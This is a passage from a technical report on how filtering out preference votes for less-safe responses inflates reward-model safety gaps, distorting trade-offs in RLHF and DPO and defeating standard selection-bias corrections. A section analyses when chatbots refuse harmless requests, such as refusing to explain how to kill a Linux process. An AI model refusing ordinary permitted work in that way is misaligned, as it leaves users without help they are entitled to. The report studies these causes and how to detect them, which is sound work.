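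Ordinary datasets can also fail the condition by chance. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses a simple sufficient condition: the comparisons connect all the items, and each item in every compared pair has won at least once. If 70% of annotators prefer one response and ten of them vote, the chance that all ten agree is about 3%, and with twenty votes it is below 0.1%. More votes therefore solve the problem in unfiltered data, but filtered results are always one-sided, however many people vote.

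Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so the reward gap that best fits any single pair is infinite even without a filter. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, illustrate this with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first and second options 1,000 times but the first and third only once. The first option wins that single comparison with probability 0.73, which makes its estimated lead over the third plus infinity. If it loses, the estimate is minus infinity. A network that scores similar pairs alike can average out such errors, because some are positive and others negative. The errors don't cancel in filtered mixed pairs, because every infinite gap favours the safe response.

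To see what happens when pairs share parameters, suppose the reward is

r = a × usefulness + b × safety,

where safety is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. Fitting the weights a and b to comparisons is a logistic regression on the differences between responses. Raising b improves the fit to every surviving mixed pair and leaves the matched pairs unaffected, so b has no finite best value. Butler and Whelan use Albert and Anderson's term for this, *quasi-complete separation*: some setting of the weights ranks some comparisons correctly and ties on all the others. The fitted probability is 1 for the comparisons it ranks correctly. In *complete separation* there are no ties, and every fitted probability is 1. That is the situation in the dataset of Kumar and colleagues, which contains only mixed pairs with a safe winner.

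This assumes that the network can identify from the text which response is labelled "safe". If it identifies the right one in only 95% of the surviving mixed pairs, and has no other information, the best gap is finite, at log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. That number depends on how easily the network can recognise the label, not on people's preferences. In the filtered mixed pairs, predicting the winner is the same task as predicting the safety label, so the part of the reward model that learns from them is in effect a safety classifier.

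### What determines the size of the gap

A finished reward model has finite score gaps because training stops. Lambert reports that developers usually train for one epoch (one pass through the data) to avoid overfitting. Touvron and colleagues did the same for Llama 2 after finding that longer training could overfit. A higher learning rate also produces larger gaps in the same number of passes, because each step is larger.

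Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, would keep the gap Δ finite. If a developer adds (λ/2)Δ² to the loss of a pair that the safe response always wins, the loss is lowest when σ(−Δ) = λΔ. The gap is then 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001, whether 55% or 95% of annotators originally preferred the safe response. According to Lambert, most reward models have no regularisation beyond the standard loss.

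Touvron and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 reward models using the AdamW optimiser with a weight decay of 0.1, which shrinks the parameters at every step. At the highest learning rate they report for these models, 0.00001, each step shrinks the parameters by about one part in a million. One pass through all 2.9 million comparisons they list, in batches of 512, takes about 5,700 steps, so the total shrinkage is below 0.6%. The length of training must therefore have limited the gap far more than weight decay did.

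Adding a margin to the loss makes the gap larger. For a pair won by the safe response, Touvron and colleagues used the loss −log σ(Δ − m), where Δ is the gap and m is larger when the annotator rated the difference between the responses as clearer. The gradient that widens the gap then has size σ(m − Δ). At a gap of 2, a margin of 1 raises the gradient from 0.12 to 0.27, and after long training the gap is roughly m larger than it would be without the margin. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the team saw diminishing improvements after scaling.

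Developers normally notice excessive gaps by testing on comparisons they kept out of training. An overconfident reward model does badly on comparisons where the less likely response won, so its test loss rises. Zhu and colleagues report that this is common after the first epoch. If the same filter has removed the reversed comparisons from the test set, a larger gap always reduces the test loss on mixed pairs. The developer can then tell that training has gone on too long only from the matched pairs.

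Zhu and colleagues' remedy for overfitting has a similar limitation. After each epoch they move the labels towards the model's own predictions, so that a single vote is no longer treated as certain. This protects against chance results in pairs with few comparisons but preserves well-supported results in pairs with many. Thousands of similar mixed pairs, all won by the safe response, look like a well-supported result, so the remedy would preserve that too.

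Reversed comparisons from another dataset can make the gap finite again. Meta's safety reward model also learned from Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and from some helpfulness comparisons, and Meta did not report applying the exclusion to either. Suppose that for every 100 surviving comparisons of a certain kind, other datasets contribute one similar comparison that the unsafe response won. The best gap is then log(100/1), or 4.6. If they contribute five, it is 3.0. The mix of datasets therefore determines the size of the gap, which equals the true gap only if the added comparisons happen to replace the deleted ones in the right proportion. The added comparisons may also have no effect on the mixed pairs that matter. If they concern everyday advice and the filtered ones concern weapons, a large network can learn a finite gap for everyday advice while the gap for weapons keeps growing.

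### Which pairs survive

The filter also changes how often each kind of question appears. A mixed pair z survives with probability p(z), and the average survival rate is 1 − q. If f(z) is the share of pairs of kind z among all mixed pairs that annotators judged, their share among the survivors is

f(z) × p(z) / (1 − q).

The factor p(z)/(1 − q) is above one where the safe response was more popular than average and below one where it was less popular.

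Suppose people judge answers by usefulness plus safety, with both weights equal to 1. In Group A, the safe and unsafe answers are equally useful, so the safe answer leads by 1 and wins 73.1% of comparisons. In Group B, the unsafe answer is 3 units more useful, so the safe answer trails by 2 and wins only 11.9%. Each group has 1,000 mixed pairs.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of safe answer minus unsafe | 0 | −3 | |
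| True reward gap | 1 | −2 | |
| Comparisons kept | 731 | 119 | 850 |
| Comparisons deleted | 269 | 881 | 1,150 |
| Share of mixed pairs before filtering | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of mixed pairs after filtering | 86% | 14% | 100% |
| Safe wins after filtering | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The deletion rate q is 57.5%, far higher than the rates that seem likely in practice, because Group B is an extreme case. The factor is 1.72 for Group A and 0.28 for Group B. If the unsafe answer were 5 units more useful, only 18 of 1,000 comparisons would survive. The reward model is therefore trained on few of the cases in which the safe answer is much less useful than the unsafe one, and in each of those few, the recorded choice is the one most annotators rejected.

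Shrinking Group B's share of the data would do less harm if the filter did not also change how often the safe answer wins. If someone removed 881 comparisons from Group B at random, the safe answer would still win about 12% of the remaining 119, and a reward model of the right form could learn the correct gap from them, though less precisely. The filter instead leaves 119 comparisons that all support the opposite ranking.

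### The weight on usefulness

The filter can make a reward model undervalue usefulness, but in the linear model the matched pairs counteract this. Two safe answers have the same safety value, so the difference in their rewards is a times the difference in their usefulness, and the filter keeps all of these comparisons. Suppose the data also include 1,000 matched pairs in which one answer is 1 unit more useful, and annotators choose that answer 73.1% of the time. On their own, these pairs give the correct value, a = 1.

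Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, prove that any dataset for logistic regression divides uniquely into a part that some setting of the weights can separate perfectly and a remainder that none can. As gradient descent continues, the weights that matter only for the separable part grow in proportion to the logarithm of the training time, while the other weights converge to the finite values that fit the remainder best. In this example the mixed pairs are the separable part and the matched pairs are the remainder, so b grows without limit while a approaches 1. The finite limit for a depends on disagreement within the matched pairs. If annotators always chose the more useful of two safe answers, a would grow without limit too.

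Real training stops early, while the mixed pairs are still changing the usefulness weight a. If the safe answer in a mixed pair is u units more useful than the unsafe one, with a current reward gap of Δ, the update to a is proportional to u × σ(−Δ). Group A has no effect on a because u is zero. In Group B, u is −3, so each surviving comparison favours a much less useful answer and lowers a. The table gives the value of a that best fits all the surviving comparisons, including the 1,000 matched ones, if training stops when the safety weight b reaches a given value.

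| | True values | b = 3 | b = 6 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness weight a | 1 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Reward gap in Group A | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Reward gap in Group B | −2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| Predicted safe wins in Group B | 12% | 77% | 96% | 99.9% |

The usefulness weight a is least accurate after short training. It recovers later because the larger safety weight explains the Group B results, which then have less effect on a. The ranking in Group B does not recover. The reward model places the safe answer first in all three cases, and does so more confidently as training continues. A correct usefulness weight is therefore no evidence that the reward model trades off usefulness and safety correctly.

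Other mixed pairs push the usefulness weight a upwards. Suppose Group B is replaced by 1,000 mixed pairs in which the safe answer is 1 unit more useful. The true gap is 2, and 881 comparisons survive. If training stops at b = 3, the best value of a is now 1.08. The filter has deleted the 119 cases where the more useful answer lost, so usefulness appears to predict the winner better than it does. When both kinds of pair are present and the weights are at their true values, the net push on a is downward unless the second kind outnumbers the first by more than three to one. The filtering rule alone doesn't determine the direction of the error, which also depends on whether the safe answers in the dataset's mixed pairs tend to be more or less useful than the unsafe ones, and on when training stops.

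If the dataset contains only mixed pairs, it does not determine the usefulness weight. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that gradient descent then makes all the gaps grow without limit, while the ratios between the weights converge to those of the *maximum-margin* solution, the smallest set of weights that gives every comparison a gap of at least 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that only these ratios are meaningful when the scale of the weights diverges. With Groups A and B alone, the smallest such weights are a = 0 and b = 1, so the influence of usefulness relative to safety tends to zero, even though the annotators gave the two equal weight. If the safe answer were instead 1 unit more useful in every mixed pair, the smallest weights would be ½ and ½. The learned trade-off therefore depends on how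 usefulness and safety are related in the surviving pairs, not on how many pairs survive in each group (731 in one and 119 in the other).

Soudry and colleagues stress that convergence to this solution is very slow. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, found that the weights point roughly in the limiting direction much earlier, while they are still small, so the solution may matter even in a single pass through the data. The proof covers only rough alignment, and it applies to linear classifiers with a loss that is simpler than the logistic one. Other optimisers, including Adam and AdamW, typically favour a different maximum-margin solution, based on another measure of the size of the weights. The exact ratios are therefore hard to predict in a large network. Whichever optimiser a developer uses, though, the ratios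 come from that choice and the layout of the data when votes go only one way.

### When over-refusal follows

Critics of safety training often cite chatbots that refuse harmless requests. Lambert gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Linux process, that is, stop a computer program, and receives a refusal to help harm "any living being". The one-sided filter does not directly remove the evidence against such refusals, so it can cause them only if something else also goes wrong. Explaining how to stop a program and refusing to explain are both safe, so the two responses form a matched pair. If 95% of annotators prefer the explanation, the filter keeps all of their votes and the reward model learns that the refusal is worse.

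A safety classifier may wrongly label a harmless explanation as unsafe. When that explanation is compared with a refusal, the filter treats the refusal as the safer response and drops the comparison if the annotator preferred the explanation. Suppose the classifier mislabels a share f of the explanations, and the reward model cannot distinguish them from the rest. If 950 of 1,000 comparisons originally favoured the explanation and 50 favoured the refusal, the filter keeps all 50 that favoured the refusal but only 950 × (1 − f) that favoured the explanation. This multiplies the odds in favour of the explanation by 1 − f, which reduces its reward lead over the refusal by −log(1 − f).

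This effect is small when the errors are spread evenly. The moderation model of Ji and colleagues wrongly flags 7.65% of safe answers, which would reduce the lead from 2.94 to 2.86. Even if the classifier flagged 60% of the explanations, 380 votes for answering and 50 for refusing would remain, and the reward model would still score the explanation about 2 higher. The refusal would score higher only if the classifier flagged more than about 95% of the explanations.

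Classification errors are rarely spread evenly across topics. A classifier that reacts to words such as "kill" may flag nearly every answer about stopping computer programs and almost none about cooking. A reward model can learn to recognise the flagged answers from the same words. No comparison favouring those answers survives the filter, so the reward gap in favour of refusing grows without limit, just as it does for bomb instructions. The average error rate of a safety classifier is therefore a poor guide to the risk of over-refusal, and a developer would need the error rate for each kind of harmless request.

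The other possibility is that the reward model learns from correctly labelled mixed pairs to favour refusals even when they are no safer. The safe response in many of these pairs is a refusal, so the model can fit the labels by rewarding safety, refusal, or some of each. If the safe response is a refusal in every mixed pair and no matched pair contains a refusal, the two fit equally well, and gradient descent starting from zero gives them equal weight. If the combined gap is 6, a refusal gets 3 points for being safe and 3 for being a refusal. On a harmless request, the answer is also safe and gets the first 3 points, but the refusal keeps its additional 3, so it outranks an answer that gets 2 points more for usefulness.

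The filter makes this confusion worse. If the true combined gap were 1, a reward model trained on unfiltered comparisons would give refusals a bonus of 0.5, too little to outweigh 2 points of usefulness. That model would still confuse safety with refusal, but filtering inflates the gap and makes the bonus large enough to produce a wrong ranking.

Matched pairs that contain refusals prevent this. If the data include harmless requests on which an answer usually, but not always, beats a refusal, Ji and Telgarsky's result implies that in the linear model the weight on refusals stays finite and only the weight on safety keeps growing. The pairs that NVIDIA's engineers added to penalise over-refusal should help in the same way. Without such pairs, nothing in the data directly trains the reward model to treat refusals of harmful and harmless requests differently.

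Lambert warns against attributing a chatbot's refusals to its training method. In his examples, the instructions developers gave the chatbot at deployment also played a part, and safety filters can intercept a request before it reaches the chatbot. He puts more weight on the guidelines developers followed when choosing their data. The one-sided filter is one such choice, but by the argument above it causes over-refusal only when combined with concentrated labelling errors or a lack of refusals in the matched pairs. How often finished chatbots refuse harmless requests has to be measured separately.

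### From the reward gap to the chatbot's answers

Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, normally the same chatbot before this stage. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and a coefficient β determines its strength. Lambert derives the best possible chatbot under this objective. It gives a response y to prompt x the probability

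π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the formula for a safe response by the formula for an unsafe one cancels Z(x). The odds of the safe response over the unsafe one become

odds under the reference model × exp(Δ / β).

Because the gap appears in an exponent, errors in it can have large effects. Suppose β = 1 and we use the reward model that stopped training at b = 6. In Group A, the learned gap of 6 multiplies the odds of the safe answer by about 400, while the true gap of 1 would multiply them by 2.7. In Group B, the learned gap of 3.2 multiplies the odds by about 25, while the true gap of −2 would multiply them by 0.14. If the reference model gave the two Group B answers equal probability, the chatbot would choose the safe one 96% of the time instead of 12%.

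With a weaker penalty, the error in Group A matters less and the error in Group B matters more. At β = 0.1, Group A's true gap of 1 already multiplies the odds of the safe answer by about 22,000, so the unsafe answer almost disappears and exaggerating the gap changes little. In Group B, the learned gap has the wrong sign, so the chatbot almost always gives the safe answer when the true gap would have led it to almost always give the unsafe one.

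Touvron and colleagues used an even weaker penalty, with β between 0.005 and 0.01, but they first *whitened* the scores, rescaling them to a standard spread. Whitening cancels growth that affects all differences in reward equally, but not growth in the safety weight alone. Suppose half the responses are safe, and usefulness varies independently of safety with a standard deviation of 1 and has a weight of 1. One unit of usefulness then corresponds to 0.89 of a standard deviation in the total score when the safety weight is 1, but only 0.32 when it is 6. Whitening thus turns an inflated safety gap into a weaker reward for usefulness. With β = 0.01, a difference of 0.32 is more than enough to decide between two equally safe answers, so the weaker reward mainly affects choices in which usefulness and safety conflict.

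Meta also limited the safety reward model's influence by using its score only if the prompt was tagged as likely to draw an unsafe response or the score fell below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the chatbot was trained on the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe responses. The tags and threshold protect ordinary requests from an inflated safety gap, but borderline medical questions could easily receive a tag.

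The formula describes an optimum that real training may never reach. Touvron and colleagues ran this stage for only 200 to 400 iterations. For most of the project they instead used *rejection sampling*, in which they generated several responses to a prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and trained the chatbot on it. This method uses only the order of the scores. In Group A it would choose the safe answer whether the gap was 1 or 10. In Group B it would choose the unsafe answer with the true gap and the safe answer with any of the learned gaps.

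Some developers skip the separate reward model and use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot's probabilities directly from the comparisons. The chatbot then serves as the reward model, and its reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised that response's probability. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out that if one response always wins, then at the optimum the reward gap is infinite and the losing response has zero probability, however large β is. The KL penalty therefore no longer keeps the chatbot near the reference model on those pairs.

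The winning response can also lose nearly all its probability. The same paper shows that if each response has its own parameter and no response appears in more than one comparison, DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever every losing response has zero probability and every winning response has some positive probability, however small. For the sleeping-pill question, a chatbot could meet this condition by never giving the dosing schedule, almost never giving the cautious referral, and nearly always giving some third answer that no annotator saw.

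## What the remaining data can identify or bound

From the filtered comparisons alone, we cannot recover the preferences that annotators originally expressed on mixed pairs, however many comparisons remain. Matched pairs and a count of the deletions provide some of the missing information, and a model of how people choose can provide more if it is correct.

### Different histories that leave the same data

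The safe response wins every kept mixed pair, so the recorded winner carries no information. An analyst can still see how often each kind of pair appears. Let k(z) be the share of kind z among the kept mixed pairs and f(z) its share before filtering. As before,

k(z) = f(z) × p(z) / (1 − q).

The analyst knows how often each kind of pair appears in the remaining data, but a kind of pair could be rare there because annotators seldom saw it or because they seldom preferred the safe response.

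The following proof, an original derivation, shows that nothing in the kept pairs separates these explanations. Choose any function p\*(z) that is greater than zero and at most one, and for which the sum (or integral) C of k(z)/p\*(z) over all kinds of pair is finite. Imagine that annotators judged mixed pairs in the proportions

f\*(z) = k(z) / (C × p\*(z)),

which add up to one, and preferred the safe response with probability p\*(z). The filter keeps each kind in proportion to f\*(z) × p\*(z) = k(z)/C. Since the k(z) add up to one, the kept proportions are exactly k(z). The imagined history produces the same data as the real one, and p\* was almost arbitrary, so the kept pairs do not identify p(z).

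The two-group example from the previous section had 731 kept comparisons in Group A, where the two answers were equally useful, and 119 in Group B, where the unsafe answer was much more useful. Each of these histories leaves exactly those numbers:

| History | Group A judged | Safe preferred in A | Group B judged | Safe preferred in B | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1,000 | 73.1% | 1,000 | 11.9% | 1,150 |
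| Unanimous annotators | 731 | 100% | 119 | 100% | 0 |
| Group order reversed | 7,310 | 10% | 140 | 85% | 6,600 |

The analyst can't even tell in which group the safe response was more popular. The ratio of mixed to matched pairs doesn't help unless the analyst knows what it was before filtering. In the second history the filter deleted nothing, and a dataset like NVIDIA's, in which engineers chose the winners by policy, would look the same. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, warns that analysts may need very many observations to tell random from non-random missingness in paired comparisons, but no number of observations is enough here.

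Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, proved a general version of this result. The distribution of an outcome given x can be recovered from selected data alone, without extra assumptions, if and only if selection is independent of the outcome given x. This condition fails for mixed pairs under the one-sided filter, because a comparison is kept exactly when it favours the safer response. In the simplest case, their proof constructs two models that give the same distribution for the selected data but different distributions for the population. However, they assume that every combination of values has a positive probability of appearing in the selected data. The filter violates that assumption, so a direct proof is useful.

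Ecologists face a similar problem when they map a species from records of where people have seen it. Many koala sightings in one valley may mean many koalas or many walkers. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) shows that records of presence alone cannot separate a species' overall abundance from the overall rate at which people report it, however many records there are. According to *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data* (2012), such records give, at best, only relative intensities. Similarly, a curator who knew how often annotators had judged each kind of mixed pair, f(z), could divide k(z) by f(z) to get p(z) up to an unknown constant. The curator could then say, for example, that the safe response was six times as likely to be preferred in Group A as in Group B, but not how likely it was in either group. Without f(z), the curator could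 not determine even that ratio.

Collecting more filtered comparisons reduces sampling error but not selection bias. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated judge that favours long answers. If developers have no unbiased human ratings, judging more answers only makes the biased estimate more precise. Similarly, a million filtered comparisons would give a very accurate estimate of k(z) but leave p(z) as uncertain as before.

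### What matched pairs add

The filter keeps every matched pair, in which both responses are safe or both are unsafe. With enough votes, these pairs identify how often people prefer one response to another within the same group, and under the Bradley–Terry model they also identify the differences in reward within that group. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) defines identifiability relative to the graph of which items people have compared, with every reward determined up to one arbitrary constant if the graph is connected. Matched pairs alone never link a safe response to an unsafe one, so the graph for each prompt splits into a safe piece and an unsafe piece, each with its own constant. Adding 5 to the reward of every safe response would leave the probability of every matched comparison unchanged.

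Only one number per prompt therefore remains unknown. Suppose the sleeping-pill question has two cautious answers and one dosing schedule, and 73.1% of annotators prefer the first cautious answer to the second. The first answer's reward is then 1 higher than the second's, so its gap over the dosing schedule is also 1 larger. The two gaps could be 5 and 4, or −1 and −2.

A parametric model can share this unknown number between prompts. In the linear model of the previous section, the reward is a × usefulness + b × safety. Matched pairs give a = 1 and contain no information about b. The reward gap is b in Group A and b − 3 in Group B. The data identify the difference of 3 between these gaps, so the odds of preferring the safe response are about 20 times as high in Group A as in Group B. The value of b remains unknown, and the win rates depend on it. At b = 0, the safe response wins 50% of comparisons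 in Group A and 5% in Group B. At b = 4, it wins 98% and 73%.

This extrapolation assumes that annotators value usefulness in the same way whether or not one of the answers is unsafe. But an annotator might compare two safe answers carefully for usefulness and reject any unsafe answer, however useful it is. The matched pairs would then poorly predict that person's choices in mixed pairs. The model also assumes that safety is worth the same amount for every prompt, but its value probably differs between a question about sleeping pills and one about bombs.

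The kept data allow a partial check of the single usefulness weight a. An analyst can estimate the weight separately from pairs of safe answers and from pairs of unsafe answers. If the two estimates differ, the single weight is wrong, and the model needs one weight for each kind of pair. If they agree, the model gains some support, but the check uses no mixed pairs, so the estimates could also agree if annotators reject unsafe answers on sight.

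### Whether preferences carry over to new kinds of pair

Whether a reward model can learn from some kinds of pair and predict others is partly an empirical question. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, approach it with ideas from causal inference. They treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment, and the annotator's preference as its outcome. Three assumptions are then enough to identify what people would prefer in any pair:

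- *Consistency*: the recorded label is the preference that the annotator has for the pair shown.
- *Unconfoundedness*: which pair someone sees is unrelated to what that person would prefer.
- *Positivity*, also called overlap: every pair has some chance of being shown.

*Latent positivity* is a weaker condition used in place of positivity, because no dataset contains every possible text. It requires every combination of the response features that affect reward, such as correctness or tone, to have some chance of appearing. If two features always occur together, no method can determine which of them people like.

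Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when features almost always occur together. They took responses from UltraFeedback with scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the reward as one quarter of the first score plus three quarters of the second. They built training sets in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees. With no correlation in training, the reward model picked the preferred response in 69.3% of new pairs like those it was trained on, and in 64.5% of pairs where the two scores were negatively correlated. With a training correlation of 0.9, accuracy fell only slightly, to 67.6%, on pairs like the training pairs, but dropped to 57.8% on the negatively correlated pairs. The correlation across UltraFeedback is 0.63, so ordinary preference data may already cause much of this loss.

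A second experiment removed the overlap completely. It used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with synthetic labels added so that each pair had a winner on both criteria. In one training set, pairs from the helpfulness collection had only helpfulness labels, and pairs from the harmlessness collection had only harmlessness labels. The reward models were tested on the missing combinations, such as which response to a harmful prompt is more helpful. All three network designs scored just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose when the researchers added some of the missing combinations to the training data.

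These results are a reason to doubt that a large network will generalise preferences from matched to mixed pairs as well as the linear model does. However, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar study a different problem, namely which texts appear and who judges them. Under the one-sided filter, every kind of mixed pair with p(z) above zero can still appear in the training data, so positivity can hold for the texts even though one of the two outcomes can never appear for these pairs.

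Of their three assumptions, unconfoundedness fails among the kept comparisons, even if the curator originally assigned pairs to annotators at random. Everyone who remains in the data with the sleeping-pill pair preferred the cautious answer, while people who would have preferred the dosing schedule remain only with other pairs. The pair a person appears with is therefore related to that person's preferences.

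The remedies differ too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar improved accuracy with a network that has separate outputs for the two criteria, and improved it further by discouraging the network from encoding which criterion an example came from. They also recommend that developers collect unusual combinations of features. These measures don't restore deleted votes. If a curator collected a thousand more mixed pairs with useful but unsafe answers and ran the same filtering script on them, the script would only add more wins for the safe answers.

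### Why the standard corrections fail

The usual correction for selective data is *inverse-probability weighting*. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) describes it for hiring, college admissions and loans, where an institution knows the characteristics of every applicant but sees outcomes only for those it selects. The analyst weights each complete record by one divided by its probability of selection. If a bank approves one in four applicants of some type, each approved applicant of that type gets a weight of four, representing themselves and three rejected applicants.

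This works only if the rejected applicants would have had similar outcomes to the approved ones, and if every type of applicant has some chance of approval. The filter, however, selects comparisons by their outcome. It keeps every mixed pair won by the safe response, so each gets a weight of one, and it drops every reversed comparison, leaving no record to weight. Weighting by these probabilities therefore changes nothing. An analyst could instead weight each kept pair by 1/p(z), where p(z) is its overall chance of being kept given its text. That would restore the original mix of questions, with Group A and Group B each back at 1,000, but the safe response would still win all 2,000. The calculation also needs p(z), which is the quantity the analyst wants to find.

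*Doubly robust* methods combine weighting with a model that predicts the missing outcomes, and give the right answer if either component is correct. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) lists them among the classical methods for data missing at random, where selection depends only on what the analyst observes. For one kind of mixed pair, the estimate is the average of

m + R(Y − m) / π,

where m is the predicted probability that the safe response wins and π is the probability that the pair is kept. Suppose an analyst somehow has the correct values for the sleeping-pill question, m = 0.7 and π = 0.7. The second term is 0.3/0.7 for the 70% of comparisons that remain and zero for the rest, so it averages 0.3. The estimate is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The method takes a correct prediction and turns it into the wrong answer that the filter implies, and it does so whatever value of m the analyst starts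 with.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to preference learning for a different purpose. Its correction term protects against errors in the preference model, for example if people's choices don't follow Bradley–Terry. The correction needs recorded votes that contradict the model when the model is wrong, but in mixed pairs the filter has deleted all the votes for the less safe response.

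### Heckman's correction and ratings of preference strength

Economists developed a method for selection that does depend on the outcome. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that became a famous article in 1979, considered the wages of women. Survey data contain a wage only for women who work, and they may work because they can earn more than other women with the same education. Heckman wrote one equation for the wage and another for the decision to work, and let their unexplained parts be correlated. If these parts follow a joint normal distribution, the expected wage among working women is

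xβ + cλ,

where xβ is the wage equation for all women and c reflects the correlation. The term λ gets larger as a woman's probability of working falls. The analyst first estimates this probability from data on women who work and women who don't, computes λ for each working woman, and then includes λ as an extra variable in the wage regression.

The first step of Heckman's correction is to estimate the probability of selection, which requires records of the unselected cases. Heckman notes that an analyst cannot do this from a truncated sample, and the one-sided filter usually leaves only that.

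In practice the method also needs a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. For example, having young children might affect whether a woman works without affecting the wage an employer would offer her. Without such a variable, the correction depends entirely on the assumed shape of the λ curve. No such variable can exist for mixed pairs, because R = Y and so anything that changes the chance of keeping a comparison does so by changing the preference.

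Heckman treats an older model by the economist James Tobin as a special case in which the same quantity determines both selection and outcome. An analyst can still learn something in that case because the outcome has a size as well as a sign. The same may be true of preference data that includes ratings of how strongly annotators preferred the winner, which Touvron and colleagues collected from Meta's annotators. If those ratings are kept, the remaining mixed pairs do not all have the same outcome. This suggestion is original to this report, and nobody appears to have tested it on filtered comparisons.

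Suppose an annotator's strength of preference is the reward gap Δ (safe response minus the other) plus logistic noise. The annotator picks the safe response if this total is above 0 and rates it "significantly better" if it is above 2. (An analyst could estimate the second threshold from matched pairs, where votes in both directions survive.) The share of kept comparisons rated "significantly better" is then σ(Δ − 2)/σ(Δ), which is 37% in Group A, where the gap is 1, and 15% in Group B, where it is −2. A low share would therefore suggest that the filter had deleted many votes for the less safe response.

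The share never falls below 13.5%, however unpopular the safe response is, and with 119 comparisons in Group B the sampling error is about 3 percentage points. So the analyst could tell Group B from Group A, but not a gap of −2 from a gap of −6. The result depends on the logistic curve holding for the deleted votes, which the analyst can't check without them.

### What case-control studies can and cannot lend

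An appealing argument for ignoring the filter comes from epidemiology. A *case-control study* selects people by outcome, for example 500 patients with a disease and 500 people without it. *The Logit Model and Response-Based Samples* (Xie and Manski, 1989) restates the well-known result that if the probability of disease follows a logistic model, selecting by outcome changes only the estimated intercept, and the other coefficients can be estimated as if the sample were random. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that even without a logistic model, the odds ratio can be recovered when selection depends only on the outcome, although the probability itself cannot.

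Reward models are logistic, and in mixed pairs the safety weight b acts as the intercept. If a curator kept a random one in ten of the reversed comparisons, the odds in favour of the safe response would be ten times too high in every kind of mixed pair. Each reward gap would be too large by log 10, or 2.3, but the differences between gaps would still be correct. If the curator kept one in a thousand, each gap would be too large by 6.9. The error grows without limit as the fraction approaches zero. When no reversed comparisons remain, the mixed pairs can't be used to estimate the other coefficients either, just as a case-control study can't estimate them without controls.

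Xie and Manski also warn that, even when both outcomes are available, researchers should not rely on the result unless they really believe the logistic model, because under other models selecting by outcome can distort every coefficient.

Other work on reward models also uses data with only one known outcome. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses records of users copying a chatbot's answers. Copying shows that a user liked the answer, but many users who like an answer don't copy it, so there are no definite negative examples. The researchers still have the uncopied answers, though, and can estimate how likely each one is to have pleased its reader. After the one-sided filter, an analyst has no equivalent of the uncopied answers.

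### What the number of deletions adds

A single extra number improves matters considerably. Suppose the curator reports how many mixed pairs the filter deleted. For each kept pair of kind z there were, on average, (1 − p(z))/p(z) deleted ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model this ratio is exp(−Δ(z)). Averaging over the kept mixed pairs gives an identity, which is an original derivation:

mean of exp(−Δ) over kept mixed pairs = q / (1 − q) = deleted / kept.

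We can check the identity on the two-group example. Multiplying the 731 kept comparisons in Group A by exp(−1) gives 269, and multiplying the 119 in Group B by exp(2) gives about 880. The total is about 1,150, and 1,150/850 = 1.35. If Bradley–Terry doesn't hold, the identity is still true with (1 − p)/p in place of exp(−Δ).

A developer could use the identity to test a finished reward model. In the previous section, training that stopped at a safety weight of 6 gave gaps of 6 in Group A and 3.2 in Group B. If those gaps were right, the filter would have deleted about 7 comparisons for the 850 it kept. It actually deleted 1,150, so the reward model greatly overstates how much people preferred the safe answers.

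Passing the test would prove much less, because one equation cannot determine the gap for every kind of pair. The average is also sensitive to rare pairs, because a kept pair with a gap of −6 stands for about 400 deleted ones. Whether one such pair happens to be kept can noticeably change the result. If nobody ever prefers the safe response in some kind of pair, pairs of that kind add to the count of deletions but none are kept, so the two sides of the identity no longer match.

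With the linear model, one equation is enough. The matched pairs give a = 1, so the only unknown is b, and the identity becomes

exp(−b) × (731 + 119 × exp(3)) = 1,150.

The solution is b = 1.00, the true value, so the analyst recovers the safe response's win rates of 73.1% and 11.9% without seeing any reversed comparisons. But this relies on the untested assumption that usefulness counts as much in mixed pairs as in matched ones. The same total would also fit annotators who ignored usefulness whenever one answer was unsafe, in which case the safe response would have won 42.5% of comparisons in both groups.

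### Bounds without a model of preferences

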